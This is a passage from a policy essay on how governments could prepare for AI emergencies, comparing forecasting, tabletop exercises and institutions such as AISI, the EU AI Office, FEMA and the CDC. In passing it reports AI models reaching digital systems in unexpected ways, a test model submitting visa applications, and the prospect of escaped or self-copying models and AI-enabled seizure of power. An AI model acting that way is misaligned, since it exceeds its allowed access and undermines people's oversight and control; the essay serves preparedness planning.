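3. Officials begin to monitor it.
4. Officials raise it with senior leaders.
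5. The leaders tell them to ignore it, watch it or bring options.
6. Officials write up the options and recommend one.
7. The leader decides.
8. Officials carry out the decision, for instance by drafting a law.

He argues that most AI safety work stops at the second stage, and that outsiders can do better by going straight to the sixth or even the eighth with a finished document. This saves time and prevents others from garbling the idea as they pass it on. His evidence is his own experience. Skipping the fifth stage is also difficult, because officials normally write options when a leader has asked for them. A stranger who offers unrequested advice has to overcome the distrust that Meyer describes, and may not know the department's budget or legal powers.

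The competition has yet to show that the method works. The organiser planned to help the best entrants get their advice to decision-makers, but he reported no case of a decision-maker receiving an entry. The 29 submissions show that people can write in this format when given a forecast and a template. To learn whether the format changes decisions, the Swift Centre would have to record who received each paper and what they did next.

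The format itself has much to recommend it. The organiser describes policy as two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how a measure would change it, and the template gives authors a place to state both. An official could put the case for the $2 billion hospital programme in a few lines:

| Option | Average cost if the risk is 1% | Average cost if the risk is 6% |
|---|---|---|
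| Do nothing | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Protect the hospitals | $3 billion | $8 billion |

These figures include the programme's price and the expected damage from an attack that would cost $200 billion without the programme. A minister can quickly see from them that doing nothing would be the more expensive mistake. This would be much harder to work out from a long report on what AI models can do.

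### Officials as forecasters

Officials may take forecasts more seriously if they help make them. They would have to say what they expect, and would learn how often they are right. They would also get to know the forecasters before an emergency, and Meyer's findings suggest that this would make a later warning easier to believe.

Friedman and colleagues tested how well officials estimate probabilities. They asked 35 questions about foreign policy. Thirty were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were about the future. Some participants answered in percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The officials were substantially more accurate than members of the public who took the same test.

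Participants who used percentages, however, tended to be more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a possible reason. Someone who is nearly sure but wants to leave room for doubt may write 95%, whereas "very likely" covers anything down to 80% on the American scale. If such events happen only 80% of the time, 95% is too high, but "very likely" is still accurate.

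Friedman and colleagues think training might correct the bias. A department could start by asking officials for short-range forecasts every month and showing them their scores. Officials need many resolved questions to notice that events they call 95% likely happen only 80% of the time. Until then, their forecasts are better used to start a discussion than to set a trigger for action. For example, if the minister's advisers put the chance of an attack at 1% and an outside panel puts it at 6%, they can look for the step in their reasoning where they disagree.

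The experiment didn't test whether officials who make forecasts are more willing to act on them. They might be, because they understand the reasoning. But an official who has forecast a 1% chance may stick to that figure despite new evidence, and one whose department would have to pay for protective measures has a reason to keep her estimate low. A department should therefore collect forecasts anonymously and include outside forecasters.

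### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise takes more of leaders' time, usually several hours. Players act as the people who would handle an imagined crisis and talk through what they would do, while a facilitator decides what happens next.

In the exercise based on *AI 2027*, players play governments, AI companies and AI systems, and decide what each would do as AI progress accelerates. Intelligence Rising covers a longer period. Teams representing countries and companies choose policies and research over several rounds, and see how their choices affect the race between them. In RAND's "Day After" exercises, players first deal with a near-future crisis, then return to the present to discuss what governments should have done beforehand. This design is the closest of the three to preparedness planning because players finish with a list of things to do now.

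An exercise can give leaders something to compare a new danger with when history offers nothing suitable. But a minister who has spent an afternoon in one vivid story about AI may expect the real emergency to follow it. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, so players who had rehearsed only that scenario might prepare for the wrong pace. Two or three exercises with different causes and speeds would prepare them better.

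Players' opinions are weak evidence that an exercise improved a government's preparations. A minister may sincerely report that it changed her thinking, then get busy with other work and do nothing about it. Facilitators who run many games can see which choices recur, such as companies racing when they would prefer to slow down, but players may choose differently when real money or lives are at stake. Stronger evidence would be a change that an outsider can check, such as a legal power, budget line or named lead agency added to the plan. Even then, the government might have intended to make the change before the exercise.

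The official planning for hospitals could build such a check into her exercise. Before it starts, she writes down who would order a hospital network taken offline, whom that person would call at an AI company and how soon money would arrive. The players then try to use those arrangements. If nobody answers the company's number, she gives one person a month to fix the problem, then calls again on a Sunday to check that the number works outside office hours.

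## Who could run the work

Phone numbers, triggers and forecasts go out of date, so some institution has to keep them current for years. It needs access to unreleased models, because the earliest signs of trouble in 2026 appeared inside the companies that built those models. It should be independent of anyone who gains or loses by a forecast. It has to be able to act within hours, either on its own authority or through somebody who has it. Its funding has to survive a change of government and several years without an incident.

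No existing institution passes all five tests. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Candidate | Sees unreleased models | Independent of AI companies | Can order action | Speed | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent forecasting groups | No | Mostly | No | Days | Donations and contracts |
| Developers' own teams | Yes, their own | No | Only inside the company | Hours | Ample, but the company can cut it |
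| UK AISI and US CAISI | Some, by agreement | Yes, except for access | No | Days to weeks | Public, but ministers can change the remit |
| UK Cabinet Office and FEMA | No | Yes | Yes, in an emergency | Hours, once somebody alerts them | Fairly secure |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Only summaries | Yes | Not over developers | Hours, once a report arrives | Fairly secure |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access to models on the market | Yes | Yes | Probably weeks | Fairly secure |

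### Those who can see the models

Developers' preparedness teams know the most and can act fastest. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra within about a day of deciding that it might be Critical. But these teams answer to executives who lose money when work stops, and they plan mainly for their own company. Mengesha also observes that developers' policies treat each hazard separately. For example, if a cyberattack disabled the safety systems at a biology laboratory, the cyber rules and the biology rules might both lack instructions for responding. Officials also can't simply combine the companies' findings. Mengesha and colleagues point out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

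Government testing laboratories come closest to having both access to models and independence from developers. AISI is part of Britain's science department, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. Developers let them test some models before release, but the agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked one result could be slower to share its next model. The laboratories don't need permission to test an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.

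Neither the British nor the American government's AI testing institute can stop a release, and politicians can change what the institutes are for. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Both kept testing, but a planner who wants someone to watch a slowly growing danger for ten years can't assume that either institute's remit will stay the same.

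Independent forecasters can publish what they believe without a minister's permission. But they can't see unreleased models, and many depend on a few donors. Sentinel had raised less than half of the budget it wanted.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative is backed by a larger organisation and is recruiting. With Metaculus, it ran a student contest on 21 policy questions, on topics such as North Korean nuclear tests, coups in Africa and Russia's economy. RAND announced that the most accurate student won $927, while the top prize for comments on what might drive the outcomes was $1,600. Rewarding explanations makes sense because an official can check a reason more easily than a bare probability. RAND may invite some of the students to become "Pro Forecasters". A government could consult them in an emergency, but would still have to give them the relevant test results.

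### Those who can act

Emergency offices have more authority but much less information. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations, which might allow them to order a data centre to shut down. They can use these powers only when existing law isn't enough, and they didn't use them even in the pandemic. Day to day, the Cabinet Office coordinates other departments and checks their preparations through the National Capabilities Assessment. As long as the Cabinet Office classes AI as a chronic risk, it has little reason to rehearse a shutdown.

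FEMA can send money, supplies and staff once the president declares an emergency, but it has no power over AI developers and no laboratory for testing models. Both offices are better suited to responding to a blackout or an epidemic after somebody else has found the cause.

California's Office of Emergency Services gets earlier information. Besides reporting incidents, large developers have to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Few public bodies have a legal right to information about unreleased models. But the developer writes the summary, and the office can't make the developer change anything. If a developer breaks the law, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

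The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the most direct way to turn a warning about a model into an order to its developer. The AI Act gives it a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI companies. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the office a formal alert with its reasons. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. If necessary, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

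The AI Office may also see the forecasts that developers make about their own models under the EU's Code of Practice. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that these forecasts let the authorities plan their response in advance.

But an alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. The panel can't demand a developer's files itself and must ask the Commission to request them. Like the EU's reporting duties, these powers may not cover internal research models. The Commission also doesn't run hospitals, police forces or power grids, so member states would have to deal with the damage.

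### A law that required a plan

Congress has already tried to make the US government turn an estimate of catastrophic risk into a plan. It passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence authorisation law. The Act gave the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA three main tasks:

1. Assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years.
2. Add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the federal response plans.
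3. Test the strategy in a national exercise.

The assessment was due within a year. RAND researchers carried it out and published it in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes.

FEMA doesn't appear to have published the strategy or announced the exercise, though it may have done some of the work in confidential plans. As far as the public can tell, the law has produced a study of the risks but no account of who would do what in response.

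This may be because an assessment is much easier to produce than a strategy. A contractor can write an assessment without any agency giving up money or power, but a strategy commits agencies to jobs they will have to pay for and may fail at. If Congress tries again, it could name one official to deliver the strategy and require that official to explain any delay in public. It should also shorten the interval between assessments, because the Act asks for a new one every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes but not for AI.

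### American deadlines in early 2027

Several newer American promises fall due within about six weeks of each other:

| Date | Who | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies that signed the White House accord | An internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and an announced process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | The same companies | Minimum standards for those controls, and a board committee meeting to review compliance |
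| 31 January 2027 | The Pentagon's AI futures committee | A report to Congress |
| About 12 February 2027 | The White House task force | A report to the president |

Congress created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set it up, with the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. It must study how AI might develop, including towards AGI, and propose how the military should evaluate, adopt and govern it. It is hard to tell from public information how far the committee has got, and its report will be the first real evidence.

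Unlike outside forecasters, the committee's chairs can act on what they learn. But they will consider AI mainly as something American forces and their rivals might use. Their job doesn't require them to decide how a hospital would get help. The committee is also due to close at the end of 2027.

President Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the accord, a set of voluntary promises, on 29 September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the companies' deadlines, which they agreed with the administration on 3 December. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face and in the Medicare portal. An auditor hired by the company is less independent than AISI, but might see much more.

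Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary promises can gradually change what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. That would take years. Until then, the government has no obvious way to enforce the accord if a company misses a deadline.

The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report.

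*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers at its first meeting. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of AI models, which match three of the four catastrophes that planners concentrate on. It leaves out the fourth, an AI-enabled seizure of power, which a task force that answers to a president would be badly placed to investigate.

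The task force's most useful project is a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Pentagon official Emil Michael will build it, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Task force leaders told AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification".

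Trump's AI task force hasn't yet said what it would do about the technology's risks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, according to the White House, the first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require companies to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In the same article, Representative Lori Trahan criticises the task force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

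Some of its members have strong powers in their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies, and the Justice Department has set up a companion task force to coordinate its AI cases. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that this task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors can punish a company for breaking the law, but they can't do much to contain an escaped model. Clayton's group can act quickly because its leaders report directly to the president and his chief of staff, but the next president could end it on the first day in office.

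### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi Jinping called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

In September 2025 a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the same four phases that China uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A company is supposed to respond quickly to an incident and review its response afterward.

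This goes further than Britain's treatment of AI as a chronic risk. Chinese regulators also have real power before a launch, because companies must register public AI services that could influence public opinion and must pass a security assessment. But these checks mostly concern a model's output, including whether it upholds "core socialist values". Like the European rules, they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because they apply to services for the public.

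Zhang and colleagues conclude that current measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators make developers test for catastrophic abilities and adopt if-then commitments. They compare their proposals to building codes that prevent fires rather than to fire escapes, so the proposals deal mostly with the first two phases. Somebody would still have to work out who contains an escaped model. Britain's influenza plan shows that a government can rank a danger as its top risk for years without being ready to respond to it.

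China also does poorly on independence. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. Outside forecasters therefore can't use them, and other governments can't tell how worried to be.

### The CDC's forecasting centre

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has spent several years on a similar problem. When COVID-19 arrived, state and local health departments needed projections but had few staff who could produce them. They found academic partners as they went along, according to *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*. The CDC then set up its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics and a national network of modellers, Insight Net, so that these partnerships would exist before the next outbreak.

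The problem predated COVID-19. *Using “outbreak science” to strengthen the use of models during epidemics*, published in 2019, notes that modellers had been prominent in recent outbreaks but health officials had found it hard to use their results in decisions. There had been few coordinated efforts to improve this, in contrast to the work on vaccines and drugs. Modellers also had very little data in the first half of the 2014–16 Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

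The centre now gives health officials estimates they can use directly. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024), which the agency was still updating in October 2026, has estimates of Rt for COVID-19, flu and the respiratory virus RSV. Rt is the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. The estimates cover the whole country, each state and smaller areas served by the same hospitals. A hospital manager who sees that Rt is probably above 1 in her area can arrange extra staff without understanding the model.

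The CDC also buys and collects forecasts from outside. For its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026), the agency gathered weekly flu forecasts from university, industry and government teams and assessed them after the season. In November 2026 it funded a new flu forecasting centre at the University of Texas at Austin (Yarbrough, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*, 2026). This gives the CDC many independent forecasts and a record of which teams have been reliable.

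It is harder to tell whether decisions have improved, because an evaluation can show how accurate a forecast was but not whether a hospital opened a ward because of it. Yarbrough writes that hospitals still prepare for flu every winter without knowing exactly when it will arrive or how bad it will be. They might know even less without the centre, but nobody has made that comparison.

The centre's funding isn't secure either. The Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the CDC's core public health funding at $9.227 billion for the 2026 financial year and the administration's proposal for 2027 at $5.485 billion, about 41% less. Some of the difference comes from moving programmes to other agencies.

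The forecasters themselves might do better than that. NACCHO, the association of local health departments, summarises a plan to move the centre's work and a related data programme out of the preparedness and response account into one for modernising data. The combined effort would get $280 million, which NACCHO lists as an increase of $65 million, though some of that may reflect the merger. The move is more worrying for a planner than the amount, because the centre was created to connect forecasts to the decisions of people who respond to outbreaks, and it would no longer share a budget with them.

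An AI version of this design would lack two of its advantages. Flu forecasters learn every week whether they were right, and they use hospital data that governments collect. Forecasters of AI emergencies would wait years for results, and the data they most need is held by companies. An AI version would therefore need a legal right to see developers' test results. It would also need forecasting questions about near misses and model abilities that can be resolved within months.

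### Whether to separate forecasters from decision-makers

The CDC's approach puts forecasters close to the people who act, and some planners would object to that. An agency gains from a low forecast if it would have to pay for the defence, and from a high one if its budget grows with the danger. It may also be slow to revise its own forecast once it has spent money because of it. If forecasters work somewhere else, officials can still ignore them but will find it harder to pressure them.

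The White House meeting of 3 December illustrates the concern. Afterwards, the administration announced that the task force and the AI companies had reiterated the government's assessment that the companies' recent discoveries bearing on cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They may well be right, but the companies have an interest in avoiding alarm. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that part of the task force's job is to keep the United States ahead in AI. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption could be more confident in the assessment if a panel with no stake in the matter had reached the same conclusion.

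The argument for having forecasters and decision-makers work together is that separation can leave forecasters talking only to each other. *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses* (2019) describes the link between outbreak forecasters and decision-makers as often limited or non-existent, so that modellers produce forecasts that officials don't know about or can't understand. There was also limited evidence that the forecasts led to better decisions. Early in an outbreak they were often too uncertain for operational use, and the number of modelling groups was also a problem for officials. The paper proposes continuing collaboration and joint training. One example is a consortium of modellers, programmers and emergency responders. In one case, modelling of the end of an Ebola outbreak helped to guide public health decisions.

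Both sides can be right because they are worried about different steps. Officials have to help write the questions, or the answers won't bear on any decision they face, but they shouldn't be present when the forecasters choose their probabilities. The forecasters can record their probabilities before meeting the officials to explain what would change their minds. The officials then decide and publish their reasons, and someone else scores the forecasts.

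This takes time, which matters little for a vaccine plant but a great deal for an escaped model. In a fast emergency, officials should act on the trigger they have already agreed on and ask for forecasts during the response.

### Three ways to divide the work

A country with a testing laboratory could divide the work among three bodies. In Britain, AISI would test models and report what they can do. A panel of outside forecasters, with security clearance and five years of funding paid in advance, would estimate when dangerous abilities will arrive and how much particular defences would help. The Cabinet Office would keep the plans, agree the triggers with the treasury and start the response. AISI would phone the Cabinet Office's duty officer about anything urgent. The Cabinet Office would use the panel's forecasts only to decide when to begin slow work, such as replacing hospital computers.

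This arrangement would fail at the start if a developer kept a model from AISI, since the other two bodies would have nothing to work with. Parliament could prevent this by giving AISI a legal right of access, but only for companies that Britain can compel. The panel couldn't publish forecasts based on secret test results, so outsiders couldn't check its record, and a minister who disliked its conclusions could quietly replace its members. The Cabinet Office might still treat AI as a chronic risk and never rehearse the plan.

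The EU could build on its existing powers. The scientific panel would send alerts, the AI Office would investigate and give orders to developers, and each member state would name an agency to deal with the damage. Because the panel's experts are independent and the Commission has legal powers, this plan depends less on companies' goodwill than the British version does. It would work best against a dangerous model that a company sells and can still withdraw, since the Commission can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even with a closed model, 27 governments might respond to the same warning at different speeds, and attackers could go through the slowest country to reach the others.

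Mengesha's registry of response plans would suit a country where no single body can take charge. A public authority would run it, and a panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. The authority could publish the scenarios but show the plans only to those who need them. It could also reward good plans with lighter regulation or time on public computers. Mengesha borrows from existing systems, such as the one in the United States where a designated agency brings together the companies in each critical industry.

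The registry would need permanent staff, because Mengesha warns that without steady investment such systems decay into occasional check-ins that provide no early warning. Companies would also have to bear costs for everyone else's benefit, so many would file as little as they could. The registry could coordinate companies and agencies but would have no power to command them. In an emergency that no scenario had covered, a cloud company, a power company and three agencies might each have a plan for something else, and nobody would have the authority to choose among the plans.
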